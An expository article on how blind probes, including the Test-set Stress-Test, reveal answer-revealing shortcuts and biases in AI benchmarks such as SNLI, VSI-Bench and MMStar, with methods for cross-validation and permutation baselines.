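# Test-set-specific shortcuts and in-distribution biases in AI benchmarks

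## What blind tests of a benchmark measure

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare AI models on some ability. The comparison is meaningful only if a model needs that ability to answer correctly. Often a model can score well without it by using clues in the wording of the questions or the answer options, or by favoring answers that occur frequently. To measure how much these shortcuts help, researchers hide part of each question, such as the image, and count how many answers the model still gets right.

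*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench to test whether models that take in video can understand the layout of a room. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions on 288 videos of real indoor scenes. In one question, the model must estimate the length of a sofa's longest side, which is 282 cm. Someone who has never seen the video still knows roughly how big sofas are and might guess 220. VSI-Bench gives partial credit for near misses. The scorer computes the relative error |ŷ − y|/y, where ŷ is the guess and y is the true value, and compares it with ten limits, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points. The score is the share of limits that the error is below. A guess of 220 is off by 22%, which is below six of the ten limits, so it scores 0.6 out of 1 without the video.

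Some objects' sizes are even easier to guess without the video. *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes three of VSI-Bench's makers, tabulates object sizes by category. Beds average 216.1 cm with a standard deviation of 17.2 cm, so answering 216 cm for every bed scores 0.9 on a bed one standard deviation longer or shorter than average. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so answering the average scores 0.2 on a light one standard deviation longer and 0 on a light one standard deviation shorter. Across all the object-size questions, a random forest (a simple statistical model that averages many decision trees) scored 61.4% on questions held out of its training, using only the object's category and some statistics about that category's sizes elsewhere in the test. Always giving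 the most frequent answer scores 29.9%.

A benchmark's test set is the part on which researchers score models. Many benchmarks also have a training split, a separate batch of questions from the same process that developers may train on. Any such separate data from the same process is called in-distribution, whether or not the benchmark's makers released it. A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability that the question's designers want to test. A blind probe is a model that receives only part of each question, so its score measures how much that part reveals about the answer.

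A blind score has to be compared with a baseline, usually the chance level. This can mean the score from picking at random among the options, or from always giving the most frequent answer, which in classification tasks is called the majority-class baseline. Always giving the most frequent answer scores higher than random picking whenever the answers are unevenly distributed, but it requires knowing in advance which answer is most frequent in the answer key.

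### Early blind baselines

The best-known blind results come from natural language inference. A model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must classify whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is that she is *not* taking money for them. A classifier that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction labels this hypothesis correctly without the caption.

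Two groups measured the effect by training classifiers on hypotheses alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier based on single words and adjacent word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) used a neural sentence encoder and tested it on ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers several genres of text. MultiNLI's "mismatched" portion comes from genres absent from the training data.

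| Scored on | Probe by | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, test | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| SNLI, test | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI matched, test | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| MultiNLI mismatched, test | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3 | 35.2 |
| MultiNLI matched, development | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5 | 35.5 |
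| MultiNLI mismatched, development | Poliak and colleagues | 55.2 | 35.2 |

All these classifiers learned from the training split and were tested on data they had not seen, so they must have exploited a shared bias, meaning a pattern found in both the in-distribution data and the test set. This bias barely weakens on unfamiliar genres, presumably because the workers wrote their hypotheses under the same instructions whatever the source text. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses written by one language model did much better on those written by other models than on SNLI. A shared bias seems to transfer better when the hypotheses in the two datasets were written in similar ways.

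An accuracy of 67% does not mean that two thirds of SNLI's questions give their answers away, since a guesser gets a third of them right anyway. Suppose a cue settles a fraction g of the questions and the classifier guesses on the rest with success rate c. Its accuracy is then g + (1 − g)c, and solving for g with the SNLI figures gives about one half. For matched MultiNLI it gives a little under 30%. Real cues are matters of degree, so this is only a rough correction. Poliak and colleagues measured the degree word by word, as the share of hypotheses containing a word w that carry a label l:

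p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" reports how often certain words in SNLI hypotheses occur with each label. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, probably because the premises are captions of people doing things.

Such a probe can miss a pattern if it has too few examples to learn from, so a negative result doesn't rule one out. Poliak and colleagues' classifier did better than always giving the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and exactly as well on the other four. Those four were also the smallest, with 10,000 examples or fewer. One of them was SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that had found features such as negation highly predictive on it.

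A blind test shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether models that see both sentences use it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the questions their blind classifier got right and those it got wrong, then rescored three strong models on each group. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the cues, which is probably right, though the second group may also contain more questions that are hard for any reader.

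Early work on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, included blind baselines. *VQA* (2015), which introduced one of the field's main datasets, reported the scores from always answering "yes" and from giving the most popular answer for each type of question. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016), a model that saw only the four answer options, without the image or question, picked the right one 52.9% of the time on the Visual7W dataset, where random guessing gets 25%. This kind of test is called a choices-only probe.

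*Ask Your Neurons* (2016) added a human comparison. On DAQUAR, a set of questions about indoor images, a model given only the question was right 17.15% of the time, compared with 19.43% for the best model that also used the image. People who answered without the images were right 7.86% of the time. Many of the blind model's answers were plausible and looked like common sense, but the human participants had common sense too. Much of the model's nine-point lead over them probably comes from its training on DAQUAR's own questions and answers.

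### Three sources of blind success

DAQUAR illustrates a recurring difficulty with blind tests, which is that quite different things can produce the same score. Brown and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that asks which of two objects is closer to the desk, where "lamp" is the correct answer suspiciously often.

Lamps might really stand near desks, and a language model could have learned this from text about rooms during pretraining, the general training that precedes any particular use. Its blind success would then come from pretraining knowledge. Or the program that writes the questions might use lamps too often, creating a shared bias in which "lamp" is overrepresented in both the training split and the test set. Or the few rooms that the designers picked for the released test might happen to contain an unusual number of lamps beside desks. That pattern would be absent from the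 training split, so it is a test-set-specific shortcut.

What a blind test detects depends on what data the model learns from. A model that answers blind without any training on the benchmark (zero-shot) can use only what it learned in pretraining. A model first trained on the training split also picks up biases that the training and test sets share. To detect a pattern that exists only in the test set, the model has to learn from the test set itself. Brown and colleagues propose training a blind model on part of the test questions and scoring it on the rest.

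Zero-shot blind tests are the most common kind, and it is easy to infer too much from either a high or a low score. On MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images across many academic subjects, Brown and colleagues report that one mid-sized model scored 49.4% with the images and 42.8% without. In the first version of their paper, they found that using a larger language model improved MMMU scores more than adding the images did, as one would expect if scores depended mostly on knowledge from pretraining.

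VSI-Bench appears to do much better on the same test. Yang and colleagues ran their models without the video, and none reached the 34.0% scored by always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. They took this as evidence that the video is essential. But that baseline is computed from the answer key, which the models couldn't access, so scoring below it shows only that they didn't know which answers were common. Some individual scores also look more like refusals than ignorance. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Flash both scored 0.0 on room size without the video, although almost any sensible guess gets partial credit. LongVILA-8B scored 47.4 on counting questions without the video because it tended to answer "2", and its score dropped by 18.2 points when it was given the video.

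Object size was the exception, as the sofa example suggests. Gemini-1.5 Flash scored 52.5 on these questions without the video and only one point higher with it. Yang and colleagues attribute the blind scores to common-sense knowledge from language training, which must explain most of a zero-shot model's score. But the random forest that scored 61.4% on the same questions had no pretraining, and it learned the typical length of a bed from other questions in the test. A model could get the same fact from either source, and we can't determine from a blind score which one it used.

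### What counts as a shortcut

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut in a benchmark of visual understanding as any pattern that makes the visual input redundant, whether the pattern comes from nature or from an accident in how someone built the test. They give the example of a question about the height of the refrigerator in a picture. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 cm tall, so a model that recalls this will score well without measuring anything. That makes the fact a shortcut in a test of visual measurement, even though it is true and may be useful elsewhere.

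One can object that regularities of the real world are legitimate knowledge, which people use all the time, and that a test which penalises their use measures something artificial. Poliak and colleagues faced this problem with a dataset whose hypotheses describe the participants in an event. Their blind classifier correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was, and they conceded that exploiting such regularities is "not strictly wrong" as language understanding. The objection is stronger for VSI-Bench, because Yang and colleagues count common sense about sizes as part of spatial reasoning. In their example, a person who knows that a drinks can is about 12 cm tall can use it to judge the size of other things in view.

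However, even when someone remembers the can's height, they still have to look at the scene to compare the can with the object beside it. The refrigerator question can be answered from memory without looking. That knowledge may be real and worth having, but if a model that cannot see does as well on a question as one that can, the question does not measure vision. Researchers in language inference had drawn a similar distinction well before, in work that Poliak and colleagues cite. Under their definition, a premise entails a hypothesis only if it raises the probability that the hypothesis is true. "Paris is the capital of France" is a poor test of inference because a model can know it is true without reading a premise.

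The reply holds, but it makes the meaning of "shortcut" depend on what the benchmark is meant to test. In a quiz on household dimensions, knowledge of the refrigerator's height would be what is tested. Where a pattern comes from still matters for predicting how a model will perform outside the benchmark, which the rule does not address. A model that relies on the typical size of refrigerators will do tolerably well in a new kitchen, but learning that "lamp" tends to be the right answer in a particular set of questions will not help it elsewhere.

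### Training failure and evaluation failure

Brown and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from biased data. A training failure happens when a model learns a bias in its training data instead of the intended ability. Researchers usually check for this by testing the model on data where the pattern no longer holds, such as VQA-CP, a version of the VQA data whose answer patterns differ between training and test. An evaluation failure happens when the test set contains patterns that let a model answer correctly without the ability being tested, a problem that better training can't fix.

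Training failures and test failures need different remedies. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) addresses training failures by using a hypothesis-only model to identify the training examples with the strongest cues, then giving those examples less weight when training the main model. Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 points. Such a small difference is hard to interpret either way, because SNLI's test questions carry the same cues as its training questions, and a model that stopped relying on them would miss some questions that other models still get right by using the cues. Better training cannot fix this problem in the test, which also makes SNLI accuracy a poor measure of whether training has improved.

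In SNLI, the training and test splits contain the same shortcuts because one process produced both, so a probe trained on the training split detects them in both. But a released test may have shortcuts of its own even when a developer trains on clean data or on none from the benchmark. A probe that has seen only the training split then has no examples from which to learn the test's shortcuts.

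## Cross-validating a blind model within the test set

A probe that trains on all of a test's questions can memorize the answers, so a perfect score would not show whether the questions contain patterns. The usual statistical remedy is cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of a dataset and predicts the rest, and then the parts swap roles. Brown and colleagues apply it to a benchmark's test questions with the images or videos removed, and call the procedure the Test-set Stress-Test (TsT).

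The designer first divides the questions into groups called folds, usually five. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions, according to *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), so each of five folds would hold 1,026. A blind model trains on the text and answers of the 4,104 questions in four of the folds, then answers the 1,026 in the fifth. The designer discards that model and repeats the process from the untrained one, holding out a different fold each time. After five rounds, every question has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A model trained and scored this way is a within-test probe.

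If "lamp" is too often the right answer to a test's questions about desks, a blind model trained on four fifths of the test's questions will learn to answer "lamp" to desk questions in the remaining fifth, whether or not the benchmark's training split has the same imbalance. If the folds are chosen at random, questions about one room can land on both sides of the split, and the model can then reuse facts about that room. It is therefore better to use grouped folds, which keep all questions about a scene together.

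### From predictions to scores

Write xᵢ for the text of question i, yᵢ for its correct answer and N for the number of questions. Let f₋ᵢ be the probe that trained without the fold containing question i, and f₀ the same model before any training on the benchmark. The benchmark's scoring rule m gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1. Then:

TsT score = (1/N) Σᵢ m(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

zero-shot score = (1/N) Σᵢ m(f₀(xᵢ), yᵢ)

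learnable gain = TsT score − zero-shot score

Both scores come from the same questions, the same marking and the same starting model, so the gain measures what the model got from training on other questions in the test. The TsT score also includes whatever the model knew beforehand, so a general-knowledge quiz could have a high TsT score and no gain.

Each question also gets a bias score, s(x), which measures how well the probe did on that question when it was held out. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct option (the "gold" option):

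s(xᵢ) = p₋ᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The bias score, which is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer, is more informative than a mark of right or wrong. Suppose the probe gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first option is correct. The probe is marked right, and the question's bias score is 0.90. If the probabilities were 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, the probe would still be marked right, but the bias score would be 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. A designer looking for questions that give away their answers would want only the first question at the top of the list.

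Numerical questions have no options over which to spread a probability, so their bias score is the mean relative accuracy that VSI-Bench already uses for partial credit. In symbols, with ŷᵢ for the probe's guess:

s(xᵢ) = (1/10) Σ_θ 1[ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

The bracket 1[ ] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

A single high bias score is weak evidence of a pattern, because a probe can assign high confidence to the correct answer by chance. Scores over many questions are more reliable, and Brown and colleagues mainly use them in bulk to decide which questions to prune.

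### A language model or a random forest

TsT has two versions, which use different kinds of model as the probe. The language-model version uses Qwen2-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. It reads the question and any answer options as plain text, so the designer doesn't have to guess beforehand what the shortcuts look like.

Retraining all seven billion parameters five times would take a lot of computation, so Brown and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each of the model's original weight matrices W fixed and trains only a correction, (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r. In the first version of the paper, they used the related model Qwen2.5-7B, set r to 128 and α to 256, and made three passes through the training folds in batches of 32 questions. All five folds took about 20 minutes on four A100 processors.

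In the random-forest version, a program first turns each question into a list of features, such as the object it mentions, its length, or the average answer to other questions about that object. The forest takes these features as input instead of the text. For a question about which of four objects is nearest to the desk, the features include how often each of the four was the correct answer in the training folds. The forest then learns which combinations of features go with which answers.

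It runs on an ordinary computer in seconds or minutes, and the designer can see which features it relied on, which is difficult with a language model. But it finds only patterns that someone thought to encode. It also works best when a template generates the questions, because a program can then pick out the object names and distances reliably. Brown and colleagues considered it impractical for MMMU and for VideoMME, a benchmark of questions about videos, because their questions are freely worded.

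### Results on five benchmarks

The current results come from the revision that Brown and colleagues released on 7 October 2026. They cover VSI-Bench, MMMU, VideoMME, CV-Bench and MMStar. CV-Bench has multiple-choice questions about counting, position, depth and distance in images. MMStar has 1,500 four-option questions, selected because they seemed to need the image. The table gives the language-model probe's scores in percent. The gains for CV-Bench and VSI-Bench are 0.1 off the differences between the rounded scores.

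| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | TsT score | Learnable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.2 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.6 |

The gain is largest on VSI-Bench, but about half of it requires very little learning. Yang and colleagues found that always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question scores 34.0% there, so a probe that learned only those frequencies from the training folds would gain about nine points over the zero-shot score. The other 8.7 points must come from something more specific, such as the usual size of a particular object. The frequencies are still a shortcut that a designer should know about, but an uneven answer key is simpler to fix than hundreds of links between objects and answers.

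On CV-Bench, the model's zero-shot score was already above the most-frequent-answer baseline, reported as 43.1% in the first version of the paper. The zero-shot score must therefore come partly from pretraining, and later training raised it by 13.1 points.

### Why MMMU shows no gain

MMMU's learnable gain is slightly negative, and a difference of 0.6 points is well within sampling error on a set of a thousand questions. This result does not show that MMMU is free of shortcuts. Brown and colleagues also report that GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images.

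These results are compatible because they measure different things. A model that learned a lot of chemistry in pretraining can often work out an MMMU chemistry question from its wording and options. Training on other MMMU questions supplies little of this knowledge, because an answer about a reaction mechanism doesn't help with a question about a painting. Qwen2-7B started with less knowledge, and training on four fifths of the test did not make up the difference.

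A benchmark can have almost no learnable gain and still be largely answerable without images, because the gain detects only patterns that recur from question to question. To find out how many questions a knowledgeable model can answer blind, a designer has to run a strong model zero-shot, as the older blind tests do. Brown and colleagues' definition counts both recurring patterns and prior knowledge as shortcuts, so a low gain alone can't show that a benchmark tests vision.

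### What the MMStar control shows

MMStar serves as a control because its creators had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. If the procedure raised scores on every benchmark, it should raise them here too. The TsT score stays under 30%, compared with 25% for random guessing. By the rough correction for guessing applied earlier to SNLI, the probe has found cues that determine the answers to about 6% of the questions.

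That is a small share, though probably not zero. For 1,500 four-option questions, the standard error of a score from random guessing is about 1.1 points, so 29.5% is four standard errors above chance. The untrained model scored 24.2%, so a blind test without training would not have revealed the problem. Removing the questions that a zero-shot model can answer evidently leaves patterns that a model can learn from the remaining questions.

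VideoMME's gain of 4.2 points is smaller than that of MMStar, the control, so it is hard to treat as a serious fault in VideoMME without finding the same fault in MMStar, which was built to avoid it. The gains on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench are 2.5 to 3.5 times as large as MMStar's.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) is an independent audit that tested MMStar's filter in another way. The auditors ran three models on MMStar with and without the images. On 20.2% of the questions, the three together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Some ties would occur by chance, so the auditors shuffled the blind results among the questions and counted the ties again. This gave 17.0% on average, 3.2 points below the actual rate, and none of the 999 shuffles produced as many ties as the real results.

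Even the excess isn't a count of questions solvable from text, because ties include questions that every model failed both times. These made up 164 of the 303 ties, while all three models answered correctly without the image on only 26. The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, and absent in coarse perception. This pattern points toward knowledge from pretraining, although Degtiarev and colleagues say that confirming it would require reviewing the questions individually. Their audit involved no training on MMStar, so it can't explain what the TsT probe learned there.

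One candidate is the filter itself. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of spatial questions about streaming video, used a text-only model to remove questions answerable from text. On two of the remaining question types, GPT-5.4 scored only 9.5% and 10.0% without the video, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper attributes this to the filter removing questions whose most plausible option was right, which left many questions whose most plausible option is wrong. A probe trained on such questions could learn to avoid the most plausible option. MMStar's overall zero-shot score is too close to chance to show whether this happened there.

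### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported much larger effects. Its conclusion and project page both describe blind gains of more than 30 points. The next table compares its results, in percent, with the revised gains. MMStar has no row because the earlier results did not include it.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot, 2025 | TsT, 2025 | Gain, 2025 | Gain, 2026 |
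|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1 | 73.4 | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0 | 56.4 | +31.4 | +17.9 |
| MMMU | 34.9 | 43.5 | +8.6 | −0.6 |
| VideoMME | 35.3 | 41.7 | +6.4 | +4.2 |

The CV-Bench gain fell by about three fifths and the VSI-Bench gain by more than two fifths. On VSI-Bench, the zero-shot score hardly changed, so almost all of the fall came from the probe learning less. On CV-Bench, the gain shrank both because the zero-shot score rose by 7.2 points and because the TsT score fell by 13.1.

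MMMU is the benchmark where the revision changes the conclusion as well as the size of the effect. The first version cited gains on MMMU and VideoMME as confirmation that exploitable regularities occur in all kinds of benchmarks, including those with questions written by people. The revised figures no longer support that claim for MMMU and support it only weakly for VideoMME. They still show that blind models can learn a good deal from the two template-based benchmarks, though the gains are roughly half as large as first reported.

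The base model also changed, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2-7B. The smaller gains could be due to this change or to anything else that differed between the runs, and the two sets of figures alone can't separate these effects. Separating them would require running both models through the same procedure on the same folds.

The random forest's result on CV-Bench also fell, from 75.5% to 56.1%. In the first version, the forest slightly outperformed the language model, and Brown and colleagues used this to argue that carefully designed features can match or beat a model that reads the text. In the revision, the language model is ahead by about four points.

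### Features that give away the held-out answer

Cross-validation requires that the probe have no access to the answer it is predicting. Hand-made features, unlike the raw text, can break this rule, because the program that computes them may have to look up that answer. The revised paper excludes features that require this lookup.

The mistake is easy to make, because the numbers in such a feature can come entirely from the training folds. Suppose that every question in a test has the answer "left" or "right", and that in the training folds "left" was correct 210 times and "right" 190 times. To capture how common each answer is, a designer adds a feature that gives the number of times the question's correct answer was correct in the training folds. For a held-out question, the feature is 210 if the answer is "left" and 190 if it is "right". The forest learns to match 210 with "left" and 190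 with "right", and it scores 100% even if the test contains no pattern.

The first version stated that it computed all statistical features only from training folds. That precaution wouldn't prevent this error. Both 210 and 190 are correctly computed from the training folds, and the leak comes from choosing which count to attach to the question. A legitimate version of the feature would attach both counts to every question, which a program can do without knowing the answer. Features for how often each of four options was correct elsewhere are legitimate for the same reason.

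Brown and colleagues check for leaks by permuting labels. The designer shuffles the answers of the held-out questions, changes nothing else, and recomputes the features. A legitimate feature keeps its value because it doesn't depend on those answers. In the example, the leaky feature would switch from 210 to 190 wherever the shuffle replaced "left" with "right", and the designer would know to remove it.

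This error can't explain the smaller gains of the language-model probe, which reads the question text and uses no hand-made features. For the random forest, the error is an obvious possible cause, but measuring how much it contributed to the 19-point fall on CV-Bench would require running the old and new feature sets on identical folds.

A milder form of the same problem affects any statistic taken over a whole test. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026), an independent study of spatial reasoning, extracted the object and room sizes from VSI-Bench's questions and answers, averaged them and put the averages in the prompts of several vision-language models. It concluded that a significant portion of the benchmark can be solved with these averages, which supports Brown and colleagues' general point. But an average over the whole test includes the answer to the question being asked. This makes little difference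 for beds, because the test has many of them, but if a category has only one object, the average is the answer. Averages computed from the training folds alone don't have this problem.

### How to read a score

Brown and colleagues describe the TsT score as a practical lower bound on how much of a benchmark a blind model could answer. A better probe might find cues that this one missed, and GPT-4o's blind score on MMMU is well above what Qwen2-7B reached even after training. But the bound holds only if the procedure is sound, because a leaky feature can push the score above what a blind model could achieve from the questions themselves.

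The choice of base model also affects which questions look suspicious. When Brown and colleagues ranked questions by the bias scores of two different language models, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Squaring 0.58 suggests that either ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The rankings are meaningfully similar, but a designer who deletes the top few hundred questions on one list will remove a rather different set than if they had used the other.

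Probes also become outdated. Qwen2-7B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it is less capable than the models that benchmarks now have to evaluate. *OVO-S-Bench* reports that GPT-5.4, given only the questions and options from samples of twelve other spatial benchmarks, scored between two points below random guessing and 42 points above it. The 42-point lead appeared without any training on the test set, but a designer who relied on a weak probe's zero-shot score might miss much of it.

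A blind model's score also depends on the scoring rule. VSI-Bench combines multiple-choice questions with numerical ones that earn partial credit, so a TsT score of 42.7% doesn't mean that the probe solved 42.7% of the questions. Many of its points come from guesses that were only roughly right. If VSI-Bench required numerical answers within 5% of the truth, the guess of 220 cm for a 282 cm sofa would earn nothing, and the same probe would score much lower. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy can differ widely from the bias score, which is the probability given to the correct option. A probe that gave the correct option 0.28 and the other three 0.24 on every question would have an accuracy of 100% and an average bias score of 0.28.

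A learnable gain can include improvements that have nothing to do with shortcuts. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on earlier work that trains models on a task before testing them, so that models already familiar with that kind of task don't have an advantage. Task familiarity can also contribute to the difference between TsT's two scores. An untrained model may answer in meters when the question asks for centimeters, or decline to guess the size of a room it cannot see, and a few training examples will correct both problems.

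Refusals are common enough to matter. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit, gpt-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of MMStar questions without the image, compared with 10.3% with it. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 20.5% and 0%. A model like gpt-5-nano could gain many points just by learning to pick an option. Reading the option probabilities avoids this problem for multiple-choice questions, because the scorer can compare them even if the model would have declined to answer. It doesn't help with numerical questions, where the model has to produce a number.

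A designer needs a different experiment to learn whether a given model relies on the cues that TsT finds. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) runs such an experiment on AI judges that try to locate the mistake in a record of another system's work. It moves one cue in the record and leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must be due to the cue. A designer could do something similar with a suspicious benchmark by replacing the lamp in a question with another object at the same distance from the desk.

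### Why a null result proves little

A blind probe may find no shortcut because it sees the wrong part of the question. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by building deliberately broken datasets that pass the test. They made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with that label, so an entailment example had the single word "Entailment" as its premise. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels and can't do better than chance, while a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there.

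Someone who thought to test the premises alone would catch that trick, so they built a second dataset that defeats both tests. It uses six code words, one added to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

| Premise has | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
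| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone carries any information about the answer. The two together determine the answer, so a model can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in the real SNLI dataset. Their classifier reached 70.10% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, solving about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these examples, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The word "camera" doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but people in the training examples tend to smile at cameras.

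TsT with a text-only probe also can't detect a pattern that links the wording of a question to some trivial property of the picture. For example, if the right answer is usually the object nearest the center of the photograph, a model can exploit that with only crude vision. A low TsT score therefore means only that this probe found little in the text, and a model may still be able to do well without the intended ability.

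A probe can also miss a pattern because it has too few examples, as may have happened on the smallest of Poliak and colleagues' datasets. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, warns that comparisons between sets of different sizes are unfair for the same reason. Within-test probes have especially few examples because they learn only from the test. At the first version's settings, each probe on a benchmark of 1,000 questions would get 800 training examples and only 75 weight updates. A pattern that occurs in five of the 1,000 questions would be very hard to learn, even if it determined the answer to all five.

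### Shuffled answers as a baseline

A better baseline for a TsT score than chance or the zero-shot score is the same probe, trained in the same way on answers that have no connection to the questions. The chance level doesn't account for uneven answer frequencies, and the zero-shot score may be low because the model hadn't been shown what kind of answer to give.

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe the general method, which was already common in computational biology. The experimenter shuffles the labels among the examples, trains and scores the classifier again, and repeats this many times. The resulting scores show what the classifier achieves when there is nothing to find. If M is the number of shuffles and g the number that score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

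p = (g + 1) / (M + 1)

For TsT, the designer would shuffle numerical answers among questions of the same type, so a question about the length of a bed might get the length of a kettle. A probe trained on these questions could still learn the units, format and typical range of answers, but not how long beds are. The difference between the real TsT score and the average shuffled score would measure only the patterns that connect a question's wording with its answer. In multiple-choice questions, the right answer to one question may not be among the options of another, so the designer can instead shuffle which position holds the correct option. This preserves any preference for a particular position, such as the third.

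The shuffled score can be far from the nominal chance level. For example, suppose a test has four questions, two with the answer A and two with B, and a probe always gives the most common answer in its training data. If the experimenter holds out one question at a time, holding out an A leaves one A and two Bs, so the probe answers B and is wrong. Holding out a B leads to the same error in reverse, so the probe scores 0%, while guessing would average 50%. The effect is much weaker with five folds and thousands of questions, but in a small benchmark it could hide a small gain.

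*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses this comparison to test whether a probe can distinguish groups of people using features from a model of brain recordings. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing. In separating people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, the probe scored 0.860, while 100 shuffles averaged 0.507 and none matched the real score, so p is 1/101, or 0.0099. In separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the probe scored 0.670, but nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well, so p is 0.099.

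The probe has to train from scratch on each shuffle. On simulated data with no real effect, *Excess Separability* compared this with a faster method that trains once and then resamples the questions. The faster method produced false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for shuffling, because resampling ignores the variation that comes from training. A hundred retrainings take little time for the random forest, but for the language model, at 20 minutes per run, they would occupy four A100 processors for about 33 hours.

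## Why a probe trained on other data can miss test-set patterns

Within-test probes are awkward to run because they have few questions to learn from and every score requires training several models. A designer who has a training split, or the program that generated the questions, could instead use a separate-data probe, which means training one blind model on data from either source and scoring it on the test. The classifiers that exposed SNLI's cues were separate-data probes.

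Brown and colleagues argue that a probe trained on other data finds biases shared across a domain but may miss those peculiar to one test set. They support this with reasoning and a diagram, but not with an experiment that compares this probe with one trained on the test set under the same conditions. The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much a test set differs from other data in its domain.

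### What each probe learns

A blind probe learns which answers tend to go with which cues in its training data. Let c stand for the cues it can read in a question's text, such as the objects named there. Let P_T(y | c) be the share of test questions with those cues whose correct answer is y, and let P_D(y | c) be the same share in the in-distribution data. After enough training on a source S, which is either the test set T or the separate data D, a good probe gives the answer that is most often correct in that source:

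h_S(c) = the answer y with the highest P_S(y | c)

Its score on the test set is the average of P_T(h_S(c) | c) over the test questions. The surplus is what a within-test probe scores beyond a separate-data probe:

surplus = within-test score − separate-data score

= average over test questions of [ P_T(h_T(c) | c) − P_T(h_D(c) | c) ]

The bracket is never negative, because h_T(c) is by definition the answer most often correct in the test. It is zero whenever the two probes give the same answer, so the separate-data probe loses points only where the most common correct answer differs between the two data sources.

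For a probe trained on separate data, the direction of a cue in that data matters more than its strength. Suppose "lamp" is the right answer to 90% of a test's two-option questions about desks, but to only 55% of such questions elsewhere. With plenty of separate data, the probe still learns to answer "lamp" and scores 90% on those test questions. If "lamp" is right 45% of the time elsewhere, the probe learns to choose the other option and scores 10%.

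Differences between the datasets matter less for numerical questions, because VSI-Bench gives partial credit on them. Kettles in its test average 23.8 cm, with little variation. If kettles in the separate data averaged 30 cm, a probe that had learned to answer 30 would be off by 26% on an average test kettle and would score 0.5. A within-test probe that answered 24 would score 1. The separate-data probe would still show that kettle sizes are partly guessable, but would understate how guessable they are.

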